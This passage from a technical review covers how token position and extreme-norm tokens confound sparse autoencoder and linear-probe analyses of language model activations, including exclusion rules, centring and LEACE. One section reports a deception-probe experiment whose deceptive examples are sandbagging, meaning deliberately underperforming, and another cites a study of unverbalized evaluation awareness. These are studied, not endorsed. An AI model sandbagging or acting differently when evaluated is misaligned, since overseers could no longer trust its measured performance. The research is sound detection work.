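The most detailed account of excluded tokens comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on the chat version, and the reverse. They chose a separate norm cutoff for each model family and listed the tokens above it:

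| Model | Tokens above the cutoff | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.05% | All BOS |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | 0.17% | 29% BOS, 71% within the first ten positions |
| Gemma-2B (first generation), base and chat | 0.19% | All BOS |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19% | 63% BOS, 26% first line breaks, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.22% | 53% BOS, 46% line breaks |

(Qwen models have no BOS by default, so the analysis software presumably added one.)

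Dropping BOS would be enough for both Gemma models and for the base Qwen model. In the Qwen chat model, it would miss 71% of the outliers, so a rule chosen for a base model may not suit its chat version. In Mistral-7B, it would miss more than a third.

The cutoffs also differ widely, so a published one can't simply be copied from one model to another. Kissane and colleagues first scaled the activations so that their average norm was the square root of the number of coordinates. They then used cutoffs of 50 for Qwen, 300 for Gemma and 200 for Mistral, or about 1.6, 6.6 and 3.1 times the average norm.

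Other projects keep extreme tokens in the data. Delisle and Tan trained their standard SAEs on all tokens except padding. They also describe OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which rescale each activation before encoding it.

### Training without the extreme tokens

Excluding extreme tokens from an SAE's training data can cause problems if someone later applies the SAE to whole texts. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on four models after removing activations whose distance from the overall mean was more than ten times the median. They compared these with standard SAEs, first on all tokens and then only on tokens below the cutoff.

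The score in the table is the unexplained variance, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always outputting the mean scores 1.

| Model | All tokens: standard | All tokens: filtered | Ordinary tokens: standard | Ordinary tokens: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.004 | 3.53 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
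| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

When evaluated on all tokens, the filtered SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma do several times worse than a baseline that always outputs the mean. An SAE's encoder multiplies its input by fixed weights, so an activation dozens of times longer than any in training can produce feature activations that are also dozens of times too large. The error is then squared. The size of the failure varies between models, and Pythia's score is much lower.

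The errors also worsen the model's predictions when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. Perplexity with the filtered SAE is 3.3 times as high as with the standard SAE in GPT-2, 2.1 times in Gemma, and 1.4 times in both Qwen and Pythia.

On ordinary tokens, the filtered SAEs are about as good as the standard ones in three of the four models, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the filtered SAE leaves 23% more variance unexplained. The cause is unclear, but it may be the choice to measure norms from the overall mean. Qwen has the most extreme tokens of the four models, so they should shift its mean the most, which would raise the effective cutoff and leave some large activations in the training data.

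The standard SAE for GPT-2 also scores 0.004 on all tokens but 0.094 on ordinary ones. Its overall score looks excellent because the extreme tokens hold most of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs them well. Scores from projects that excluded different tokens therefore aren't comparable.

A similar mismatch can occur without any filtering. Kissane and colleagues applied an SAE trained on Mistral-7B to the chat version. The SAE's mean squared error was 1,327 with outliers excluded and 724,350 with them included, although they made up only 0.22% of the tokens. On average, the error on an outlier was therefore about 250,000 times the error on an ordinary token. The chat version produces different extreme activations from the base model, and the SAE had learned only the base model's.

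The failure affected the chat model's predictions much less than the squared error suggested. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output gave a loss of 1.80 without the outliers and 1.84 with them, compared with 1.70 for the unedited model.

Kissane and colleagues don't consider ignoring the outliers ideal, and they also tried training on them. They trained the base model's SAE on a further 5 million tokens of text processed by the chat model, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With outliers included, the mean squared error of the base model's SAE fell to 1,189, close to the 1,054 of the SAE trained from scratch. For an SAE that has to work on every token, brief extra training may be better than permanently excluding the outliers.

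### Testing the Qwen-Scope SAEs again

Delisle and Tan evaluated the published Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B on texts of 128 tokens. Since they didn't know the cutoff used in training, they tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. These are their results for SAEs that use 50 features per token:

| Layer | Tokens included | Tokens removed | PC1 share | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | None | 99.7% | 1.02 |
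| 7 | Below any of the three cutoffs | 0.80% | 2.9% | 0.24 |
| 18 | All | None | 99.1% | 0.23 |
| 18 | Below any of the three cutoffs | 0.82% | 2.5% | 0.33 |
| 30 | All | None | 75.0% | 0.07 |
| 30 | Below 5 or 10 times the median | 0.82% | 8% | 0.28 |
| 30 | Below 20 times the median | 0.00% | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The tokens removed are probably almost all first tokens, since one token in 128 is 0.78%. Removing them greatly changes the PC1 share and makes the three layers look much more alike. With all tokens included, the SAE at layer 7 appears useless and the one at layer 30 excellent, but on ordinary tokens they score 0.24 and 0.28.

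At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs give the same result because the extreme norms are far above them. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 removes almost nothing. The formula for one extreme token in 128 gives a ratio of about 19.5 for a PC1 share of 75%, which would put these tokens just below that cutoff. An analyst who chose 20 after looking only at layer 18 would have unknowingly kept the extreme tokens at layer 30.

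The filter Deng and colleagues used in training the SAEs probably left the extreme tokens in at layer 30. Ordinary tokens hold about a quarter of the variance there, and the SAE leaves 28% of their variance unexplained. That already accounts for the overall score of 0.07, so the SAE must reconstruct the extreme tokens almost perfectly.

Whether the mismatch matters depends on which tokens the user analyzes. In their benchmark analysis, Deng and colleagues recorded features only at the last token of each example, where extreme norms should be rare. A user who averages features over a whole text would include the first token and could get very different results.

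### A procedure

The analyst should choose the exclusion rule based on token norms measured at every layer under study. If only the first real token has an extreme norm, dropping it is enough and is easy for others to reproduce. If delimiters or other tokens also have extreme norms, the analyst needs to exclude tokens above a cutoff set in the gap between ordinary and extreme norms. If there is no clear gap, exclusion is a poor solution and rescaling may work better.

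When comparing layers, the analyst should drop the same tokens at every layer, including any token that is extreme at even one layer. Otherwise the set of tokens changes from layer to layer, and a difference between layers may reflect only that change.

The exclusion rule should stay the same in training, testing and any intervention on the model. If the rule excludes tokens by activation norm, the analyst should compute the cutoff once on the training data and reuse it. When the analyst replaces activations with an SAE's output or adds a steering vector, the excluded tokens should keep their original activations, because the model depends on them.

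The analyst should report the rule, the text length, and the number of tokens dropped at each layer and in each class. A norm rule that drops the first period of every text, for example, may remove many positive examples if the label marks sentence ends. Text length matters because it determines how much the extreme tokens affect the result. When Delisle and Tan evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M on all tokens, the unexplained variance was 0.024 for texts of 128 tokens and 0.119 for joined texts of 2,049 tokens. Dropping the first position in the shorter texts raised the unexplained variance to 0.040.

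## Normalizing, centring and regressing out position

Excluding tokens deals with extreme activations but leaves smooth position signals in the remaining tokens. To remove those signals, an analyst has to change the activations by rescaling them, subtracting what position predicts, or deleting directions, though several common corrections remove almost none of the position signal.

### The formulas

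Let h be a token's activation, p its position, μ the average of all activations, and m_p the average at position p, so m_p − μ is the position mean. Let s_p be the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation at position p, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of all activations.

| Correction | Formula | What it removes | Position signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor | h / s | Only the units | All |
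| Unit norm per token | h / ‖h‖ | Differences in norm | Any in the vector's direction |
| Global centring | h − μ | The shared offset | All |
| Per-position centring | h − m_p | Position means | Changes in spread and other nonlinear traces |
| Per-position standardization | (h − m_p) / s_p, coordinate by coordinate | Position means and changes in each coordinate's spread | Changes in how coordinates correlate |
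| Projection | h − UUᵀ(h − μ) | Everything along the chosen directions, content included | Any in other directions |
| Regression on position | h − Bφ(p) | Whatever the functions φ capture | The rest of the position means, and changes in spread |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ) | Differences in variance between directions | All, for a linear probe |

The columns of U are the leading principal components of the position means. φ(p) is a list of functions of position, such as 1, p and log p, and B holds their least-squares coefficients.

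The one-coordinate example used earlier to split activations into position and text shows how some of these differ. The values are for positions 1, 2 and 3:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 5, 8 | 4, 5, 12 |
| Global centring | −4, −1, 2 | −2, −1, 6 |
| Per-position centring | −1, 0, −2 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Regression on a straight line | −0.5, −1, −1.5 | 1.5, −1, 2.5 |
| Per-position standardization | −1, 0/0, −1 | 1, 0/0, 1 |

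Global centring leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so position still accounts for 52 of the 62 units of squared distance. Per-position centring removes all 52, but the remaining values have magnitudes 1, 0 and 2 at the three positions, so a predictor that squares its input can still identify the position exactly. Subtracting the straight line −1 + 3.5p removes 49 of the 52 units and leaves a value of −1 at position 2 in both texts. Standardizing each position evens out the spread but fails at position 2, because both texts have the same value there and the standard deviation is zero.

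### Rescaling

Dividing all activations in a layer by one number doesn't change cosines, PC1 shares or clusters, but it helps when comparing layers. Song and Zhong report that the average norm in GPT-2 grows more than 100-fold through the network, so a distance threshold chosen at one layer won't suit another unless the activations are rescaled. But extreme tokens can distort the scaling factor. If one token in 128 has norm 50 and the others have norm 1, the root mean square norm is 4.5, and dividing by it gives the ordinary tokens a norm of 0.22.

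Giving every token unit norm is much more effective against extreme tokens. In the same text, the extreme token's share of the total squared norm falls from 95% to 1/128. Normalizing doesn't change the token's direction, though, and extreme tokens still form a tight group because nearly all of them point the same way.

Scaling activations to unit norm can also spread a position signal into coordinates that had none. Suppose an early token is (1, 0) and a late one is (1, 3), so only the second coordinate depends on position. Dividing each by its norm gives (1, 0) and (0.32, 0.95), and the first coordinate then falls with position too. An analyst who wants both corrections should therefore subtract position means before normalizing.

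The norm holds only a small part of the position signal. When Delisle and Tan regressed the logarithm of position on the norm alone, the R² was between 0.17 and 0.26, depending on the model, far below the R² for the full activation.

Whitening gives all directions the same variance. It is invertible, so an unregularized linear probe can undo it and predict position exactly as well as before. It can even increase the effect of position on clustering or principal components, because it enlarges directions with little variance, some of which encode position.

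In practice, whitening also tends to be partial. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Delisle and Tan divide each direction by √(λ + ε), where λ is the direction's variance and ε is a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 has roughly 770 times the variance of all other directions combined. After this whitening, PC1 has a variance of about 1, and the other directions have a combined variance of at most 10,000/770, or about 13. PC1 therefore keeps at least 7% of the total variance, compared with 0.03% under full whitening of the model's 3,584 coordinates.

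### Per-position centring is a regression

A regression on categories has one indicator for each position (1 for tokens at that position, 0 for all others) and one coefficient vector b_p to go with it. It minimizes

Σ_i ‖h_i − b_(p_i)‖²,

where i runs over tokens. Tokens at position 7 affect only b_7, and the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of vectors is their average. So b_7 = m_7, and likewise everywhere else. The residual is h − m_p, which is per-position centring. There is no need to solve a regression with hundreds of indicators, since subtracting averages gives the same answer.

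*LEACE* (2023), which is mainly about removing concepts such as gender from activations, proves how much this achieves. For any label with a finite number of classes (here, positions), three conditions are equivalent:

- All classes have the same average activation.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with every class indicator.
- No linear predictor of the class beats a constant guess, under any convex loss, which includes the squared and logistic losses.

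If the mean activation m_p is the same at every position p, a linear predictor of position can't beat a constant guess under a convex loss. The predictor's average output at position p equals its output for m_p, so its average output is the same at every position. Because the loss is convex, always guessing that average output gives a loss at each position no higher than the predictor's average loss there.

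Per-position centring meets the condition exactly on the data used to compute the averages, and it is the smallest correction that does. EleutherAI, a research group, proves in a post on *Oracle LEACE* that when each item's label is known, the smallest change that brings the covariance to zero leaves the regression residual plus the overall average. For positions, the result is h − m_p + μ.

Regression on smooth functions of position has a weaker guarantee. For numerical labels, *LEACE* extends its result only to the squared loss. After a regression on p, no linear predictor of p has a lower squared error than a constant on the fitting data, but a linear predictor of some other function of position may. In the example above, the straight line left a residual of −1 at position 2 in both texts, so the residual still correlates with an indicator for position 2.

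Smooth functions need far fewer coefficients than position indicators. If noise is independent between tokens, replacing T indicators with K smooth functions multiplies the average squared error of the fitted curve by K/T. With ten functions and 512 positions, the error is about 2% of the error from separate averages. Position means can change abruptly over the first few tokens, so a sensible compromise is one indicator for each of those positions and about ten low-frequency cosine waves for the rest. A model trained on data with fixed slots, such as addition problems, needs an indicator for every position.

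### What survives per-position centring

Removing the mean activation at each position leaves any change in spread, as the squared values in the example show. In models where position signals come from averaging, it also leaves the growing similarity between neighbouring tokens' activations. Per-position standardization equalizes each coordinate's spread, but a nonlinear probe can still use position-dependent correlations between coordinates.

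Even when averages are equal, a linear score can still be useful for ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that AUROC compares pairs of items, whereas the guarantee concerns average loss. This difference matters most when a position has an extreme activation in only a few texts. Suppose a coordinate is close to zero for ordinary tokens and 1,000 for extreme ones, and that 5% of texts have an extreme token at position 20. The average there is 50. Centring moves the 95% of ordinary tokens at position 20 to about −50, while ordinary tokens at positions without extremes stay near zero. Before centring, this coordinate separates position 20 from those positions with an AUROC of 0.525. After centring, with the sign reversed, the AUROC is 0.95.

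Centring can make position easier to extract. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on corrected data often extracted the removed label better than networks trained on the original data. The correction subtracts a different vector for each label, which leaves a trace that a nonlinear model can find. EleutherAI therefore recommends against training deep networks on data corrected this way. For position means, the main defence is to exclude extreme tokens before averaging.

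A BOS token at the start of every text has the same activation each time, so m_1 equals that activation and centring turns it into a vector of zeros. Cosine similarity and unit norm are undefined for a zero vector, and k-means may well put the token in its own cluster because it differs so much from the others. Standardization divides zero by zero. If rounding makes the values differ very slightly between batches, dividing by the tiny standard deviation enlarges the rounding noise to the size of ordinary activations, which is worse than an error message. The analyst should drop BOS before applying either correction and set a lower limit on s_p for other positions.

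In models without BOS, the first token's activation varies between texts, and centring removes only its average. If its norm is 50 times the usual one and varies by 5%, the remainder is about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary activation, so the token has to be removed before centring in these models too.

### Deleting directions

Projection removes the same directions from activations at every position. The simplest version deletes PC1, which mostly removes the extreme tokens' signal. Delisle and Tan's regressions showed that position is still predictable without PC1. Removing it lowered R² by about 0.16 in GPT-2, roughly the R² of PC1 alone. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing it lowered R² by only 0.01, although PC1 alone reached 0.19, so other directions must carry nearly all of PC1's information about position.

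In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the direction that best predicts position lowered the leakage of absolute position into attention by only 3%. Ruscio and colleagues estimate that only 18% of the leakage in this model comes from the residual stream and the rest comes from the causal mask, so perfect removal would have lowered it by about 18% at most. Deleting one direction achieved roughly a sixth of that, which is unsurprising since position means trace a curve through about ten dimensions. The experiment measured attention patterns, so it doesn't show how well a probe could still have predicted position.

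Deleting all the leading directions of the position means removes more, but takes any content along those directions with it. *LEACE* gives its name to a method (least-squares concept erasure) that keeps this loss as small as possible for a linear correction that works without the label. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ),

where W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. In words, the method centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with position, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it. The analyst needs positions to fit the formula but not to apply it.

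A two-coordinate example shows the drawback of this. Let c represent some content and q a position signal, each independently +1 or −1 at random.

| Activation | Per-position centring | LEACE | Deleting the position direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c + q, c) | (c, c) | (c, c) | (0, c) |
| (c + q, unrelated noise) | (c, noise) | (0, noise) | (0, noise) |

In the first row, LEACE fills in the deleted coordinate using the other one, which also contains c, so it matches per-position centring. In the second row, c lies only along the position direction, so any linear correction that doesn't use the position as an input must remove c.

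The number of dimensions lost grows with the number of categories, because k classes can take up as many as k − 1 dimensions. When *LEACE* removes 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, it deletes 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method deletes 360. With 512 positions, LEACE could delete 511 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The true position means vary along only about a dozen of these, but noise in the 512 separate averages spreads into all the others. Fitting LEACE to a dozen smooth functions of position avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee.

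Per-position centring is usually the better choice for saved activations, since the analyst knows every token's position. LEACE has an advantage when positions are uncertain, as in documents joined without markers, and when a nonlinear model will use the corrected data. LEACE applies the same formula to every token, so it can't add information about position. To erase position at several layers of a running model, the analyst has to fit the correction one layer at a time, in order, on activations that already include the earlier edits.

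A model's architecture can partly separate position from content. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained a six-layer model with 48 coordinates reserved for position and 720 for content. Dropping the 48 position coordinates would be an easy but incomplete correction, because the feed-forward blocks read both parts and can carry position into the content coordinates. It could also remove information about document structure, which the position coordinates came to represent over successive layers, with tokens from the same sentence grouped together. During training, Lequeu and colleagues also started each text at a randomly chosen position, which weakens the link between content and position. An analyst can do something similar by placing neutral filler of random length before each text.

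### What the averages contain

Position means depend on the texts as well as the model. Suppose 40% of the texts in a collection open with a heading, and a heading adds a vector v to the activation at position 2. The mean at that position then includes 0.4v. Subtracting it leaves 0.6v in texts with a heading and −0.4v in texts without one, so a token unrelated to headings gets a negative heading component. If the analyst subtracts the same means from a collection without headings, every text gets the −0.4v.

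Per-position averages computed on random tokens would contain only the model's contribution, but the model may process random tokens differently from real text. If the correction has to work on several datasets, a broad mixture of texts is usually a better source for the averages.

Late positions have a different weakness, which is that few texts reach them. Suppose an analyst computes averages from n texts and subtracts them from new ones. Each average contains some sampling error, and every new token at that position gets the same error subtracted, which marks the position again. If activations are normally distributed with the same covariance at two positions, and d is the number of dimensions, the best linear probe can tell those positions apart in the new texts with an AUROC of about

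Φ(√(d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Texts per position | AUROC for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 6,400 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.58 |

These are upper limits, since a probe would need plenty of new data to find the right direction. Even so, a correction can be perfect on the texts used to compute the averages and fail on others. He and colleagues make the same point about testing. After LEACE, a fully trained linear probe must score 0.5 on the fitting data, so that score is no evidence that the correction works on other data.

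Grouping positions helps when texts are scarce. Delisle and Tan did this in an experiment that replaced the values of SAE features with values from similar positions. Their groups double in width (0, 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on, with a last group for positions 64 onward), and they pooled all positions when a group had fewer than 32 values. The same scheme works for centring, although any drift within a group stays in the data.

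### When the label goes with position

If position predicts the label, subtracting position means also removes part of the label's own effect. Take the earlier example of a coordinate that averages 0 for early negative tokens and 1 for late ones, and is 0.1 higher for positive tokens. There are equally many positive and negative tokens, and 80% of the positive ones but only 20% of the negative ones are late. The averages are then 0.02 at early positions and 1.08 at late ones, and centring gives:

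| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Positive | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The difference at each position is still 0.1. But the overall difference between positive and negative tokens is now 0.064, because most tokens at late positions are positive, so subtracting the averages there removes most of the positive tokens' extra 0.1. In general, when an effect is the same at every position, subtracting the position averages multiplies the overall difference by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the label's variance that position explains (here 0.36).

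To estimate the effect at its full size, an analyst can also centre the label, by subtracting the share of positive tokens at each position, and then regress the centred activations on the centred labels. In this example the slope is exactly 0.1. If position completely determines the label, R² is 1 and the effect cannot be measured.

The table also shows that scores still depend on position, since late tokens score lower than early ones within each label. The analyst could instead estimate the position effect within each label and subtract that, leaving 0 for every negative token and 0.1 for every positive one. But then the average across all tokens is 0.02 at early positions and 0.08 at late ones, so it varies with position again.

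He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute are associated. No correction can then remove the attribute's linear signal both overall and within each label without also removing the label's linear signal. They tested this on four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. In all four models, the attribute that LEACE was meant to erase remained detectable among images with the same label. The difference between the overall and within-label test results grew as the association became stronger.

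Their medical example resembles what an analyst might see after removing position. In chest X-rays, a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though its overall performance was worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which suggested successful erasure. An analyst who has removed position should therefore test for it within each class of the label as well as overall.

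### Fitting on the training texts

Computing position means before splitting the texts into training and test sets makes the centred activations in each set depend on the other set. The effect is clearest at a position that only two texts reach, one in each set. Centring subtracts the average of the two activations, which makes them exact opposites. A probe that learns to score the training token as positive will then tend to score the test token as negative, whatever the activations represent.

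The direction of the resulting bias depends on the labels. When position predicts the label, tokens at the same position usually share a label, and the score is too low, possibly below chance. If the analyst has paired each positive token with a negative one at the same position, the score is too high. If the activations of the n tokens at a position were originally independent, centring gives any two of them a correlation of −1/(n − 1), so the problem is worst late in the text, where n is smallest.

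The remedy is to compute the averages from the training texts alone and subtract them from both the training and test activations, repeating this for every split in cross-validation. The training activations then have the same average at every position, so a linear probe can't use differences between those averages to exploit position. Sampling error still shifts the test activations, but the probe can't have learned those shifts. Averages from a separate collection of texts leave the same errors in both sets, so the probe can learn them.

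*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares these procedures on brain scans, using the task of predicting a person's sex from resting brain activity while controlling for brain size and age. It tests eight combinations of confound regression and standardization method, with the regression fitted either on the whole dataset or only on the training part of each split. Both kinds of regression removed the linear effects of the confounds and lowered the prediction accuracy. Fitting on the training part gave estimates closer to the accuracy on out-of-sample data.

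Other brain studies apply the same rule. *Family lexicon*, which relates language models to brain responses to familiar names, controls for name length by fitting a regression on each training set and taking residuals for both the training and test items. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes a regression on eight confounds at once, including brightness and contrast. An analyst of text could likewise regress out token index, relative position and text length together, since a probe could still use any that were left in.

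The sex-prediction study found no difference between standardizing before and after the regression. This is expected when standardizing divides each feature by a constant, because the residuals are then divided by the same constant. The same reasoning doesn't apply to scaling each token to unit norm, which divides each token by a different number.

The four procedures the researchers tested gave mixed results on datasets where the confounds were distributed differently. Corrections for position are prone to the same problem, because averages computed from 100-token reviews don't cover the later positions in a long report. Before reusing a correction on texts of a new length or kind, an analyst should check how well a newly fitted regression can predict position from the corrected activations.

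## Training and testing probes

Position can affect a probe experiment at every step, from choosing tokens to testing on new texts. Correcting the activations for position helps with only some of these steps. For example, pooling can turn a text's length into a feature even when no single activation contains it.

### Choosing the tokens

Where possible, the analyst should make the label independent of position before collecting activations. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), each prompt lists 20 objects and the boxes that hold them. One probe takes the activation at a box's letter and predicts the box's place in the list, while another predicts which of 82 objects is in the box. The researchers randomize the order of the objects between prompts, so the object probe can't beat chance by using the box's position.

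Natural text rarely allows this. If the label belongs to a whole text, the analyst also has to choose which token to probe, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well ten probes predict whether a model will output a particular marker, using several positions and four benchmarks. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 just before the model began its reasoning and 0.609 at the start of it. At later positions, scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks, but on a third, one probe reached 0.86 early in the final response.

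With so many combinations, some will score well by luck. If 50 independent combinations contain no information and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03, the best will typically score about 0.57. The analyst should therefore choose the position on one set of texts and report the score on another.

A probe's score can fall with distance from the prompt even without confounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports how well linear probes on three models predict the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was 85% to 87% at the prompt and 75% to 77% at the 20th generated token, probably because information about the review fades as the model generates more text.

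### Averaging over a text

Averaging all activations in a text makes its length linearly readable if the average includes a BOS token. Take a text of n tokens whose first token has the constant activation b, and write h̄ for the average of the other n − 1 activations. The average over the whole text is

m = b/n + (1 − 1/n) h̄.

Let u = b/‖b‖ be the direction of the BOS activation. The coordinate of m along u is

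u · m = ‖b‖/n + (1 − 1/n)(u · h̄).

If ordinary tokens have an average coordinate of a along u, the expected value is

a + (‖b‖ − a)/n.

In this expression, only n differs between texts. A linear probe with weights u therefore ranks texts by length, shortest first, and any threshold on its score separates shorter texts from longer ones.

In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the BOS norm is about 594 and an ordinary token's norm is about 42. The table assumes that ordinary activations are independent, average zero, and spread evenly over the model's 3,072 coordinates:

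| Tokens in the text | BOS term, 594/n | Length of the rest of the average | Noise along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.7 | 9.2 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

If one class has 20-token texts and the other has 100-token texts, a probe can separate them perfectly without using their content. Even at 2,000 tokens, the BOS term is about 18 times the noise. The true noise is larger because tokens in a real text share a topic and a style, but a factor of 18 leaves a wide margin for this.

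Rescaling doesn't solve this. When each average is scaled to unit norm, its cosine with u is still about 0.96 for 20 tokens and 0.82 for 100. Scaling every token to unit norm before averaging shrinks the BOS term to 1/n, which is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.01 for 100, but that difference is still about ten times the noise in the shorter text. Leaving BOS out of the average and dividing by n − 1 removes the term exactly.

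A probe can still infer n, the number of positions pooled, in two weaker ways. The average of the position means over the first n positions changes with n, which a linear probe can use. The spread of the pooled vectors also shrinks as n grows, which a nonlinear probe can use. To check for both, the analyst can train linear and nonlinear predictors of 1/n on the pooled vectors.

### Last-token, maximum and attention pooling

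A probe on the last token avoids averaging, but the last token's position is the length of the text, so any position signal in its activation is also a length signal. The activation may also depend more on a closing phrase or a chat marker than on the passage of interest. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each of ten words contributes to the next-word prediction through each layer of four models. The most recent words contributed most, and increasingly so in deeper layers. This pattern was nearly the same on scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99.

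Taking the maximum score over all tokens tends to give long texts higher scores, because they have more chances of producing one. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 100-token text triggers a false alarm 1% of the time and a 10,000-token text 63% of the time.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. EleutherAI's version adds a learned multiple of each token's position to that token's attention score, so the probe uses position directly. With a multiple of 0.1, a token gets about 148 times as much weight as an otherwise identical token 50 positions earlier. A very large multiple turns the attention probe into a last-token probe. The analyst can measure how much this position term contributes by retraining the probe with the multiple fixed at zero.

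No pooling rule works best on every dataset. In EleutherAI's experiments, averaging activations across tokens did better than using only the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Choosing a rule by accuracy alone may therefore select the one that suits the layout of the training texts.

### A deception probe under two pooling rules

A 2026 experiment on deception probes measured how much the pooling rule can change a result. A researcher used activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to train probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing responses. The test set had 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, in which the deceptive ones were cases of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). One probe used the average over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens. The researcher then replaced every test response with a fixed sentence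 that gave the same selected answer, and scored both probes again:

| Pooling rule | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement appears to help under one pooling rule and hurt under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). With the template, both probes still ranked honest responses above deceptive ones more than half the time, so neither was a working detector.

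The researcher acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate position from wording, length or format. The template changed all of these at once and removed the reasoning that had determined whether a response counted as deceptive. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so the difference between the rules may come partly from what the two probes learned. The confirmatory test used only one template and one held-out model from the Llama family. In exploratory runs on Gemma-2-9B-it, the template barely changed the score under whole-response pooling.

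The BOS term can't explain the result, because the averages included only response tokens. The weaker length signals could still contribute, as could the position of the answer, which the template always put near the end. Testing templates that differ in only one of these respects would help separate their effects.

### Norm and direction

Extreme norms distort averages, but differences in norm don't explain every successful probe. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes in seven models, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations scaled to unit norm had nearly the same accuracy across layers as probes trained on raw activations, while probes trained on the norm alone stayed near chance.

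For these concepts, the useful information is evidently in the direction of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva measured their concept directions at the last prompt token, where norms vary little in the Llama and Qwen models. That may be one reason the norm-only probes did poorly in those models, but they did no better in Gemma-2-9B-it, where norms at that token vary widely.

This result doesn't rule out position as a confound. Delisle and Tan's regressions showed that the norm holds only a small part of the position signal, so a probe on unit-norm activations can still use the rest. A norm-only probe is an easy check for one problem, but the analyst needs other controls for position.

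### Splitting the data and fitting the probe

All tokens from one text should go into the same part of the split. Neighbouring tokens often have very similar activations, so if token 100 is in the training set and token 101 of the same text is in the test set, the probe is tested on nearly the same activation it was trained on. Mehrafarin and Konstas keep all activations from one question in the same fold for this reason. This prevents leakage between neighbours, but the probe can still rely on a layout that all the texts share.

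Balancing the classes doesn't remove the effect of position either, unless the analyst balances them at each position.

The usual penalty on large probe weights can favor a position signal over the concept. The probe needs a weight of 1/s to change its score by 1 along a direction where activations have spread s, so the penalty is proportional to 1/s². If length and the concept predict the label equally well but length has ten times the spread, the penalty for using length is a hundredth as large. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardize each coordinate so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate. Standardizing reduces the position signal's advantage but may not remove it, because the signal can extend over many coordinates.

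### What each control can rule out

No single control covers every route by which position can enter:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position-only baseline | Position and length alone account for the score | Other differences between the classes, such as wording |
| Examples matched on position and length | The probe ranks examples by position or length | Wording and format |
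| Held-out positions | The probe's rule works only at the training positions | A position signal that continues smoothly into the new range |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The share of positive labels at each position accounts for the score | Wording and format |
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Overfitting accounts for the score | Position |
| Model with random weights | The input and the architecture alone account for the score | Position signals that arise in training |

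**Position-only baselines.** Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether an AI agent represents how its calls to external tools depend on one another. Their probe used activations from Qwen3-32B to predict whether the output of one call supplies an input to a later one. A baseline given only the positions of the two calls, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and the relative position of the later call reached an AUROC of 0.792, against 0.869 for the probe. With labels shuffled across all examples, the average AUROC was 0.491. The probe's advantage over shuffled labels is therefore 0.38, but only 0.08 of that goes beyond position.

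On a benchmark where the agent plans all its calls at once, the probe added nothing beyond position. For indirect dependencies, which pass through an intermediate call, position alone scored 0.891 and the probe scored 0.888. In the original setting, position scored 0.823 on indirect dependencies and the probe scored 0.986. How much a probe adds beyond position therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model.

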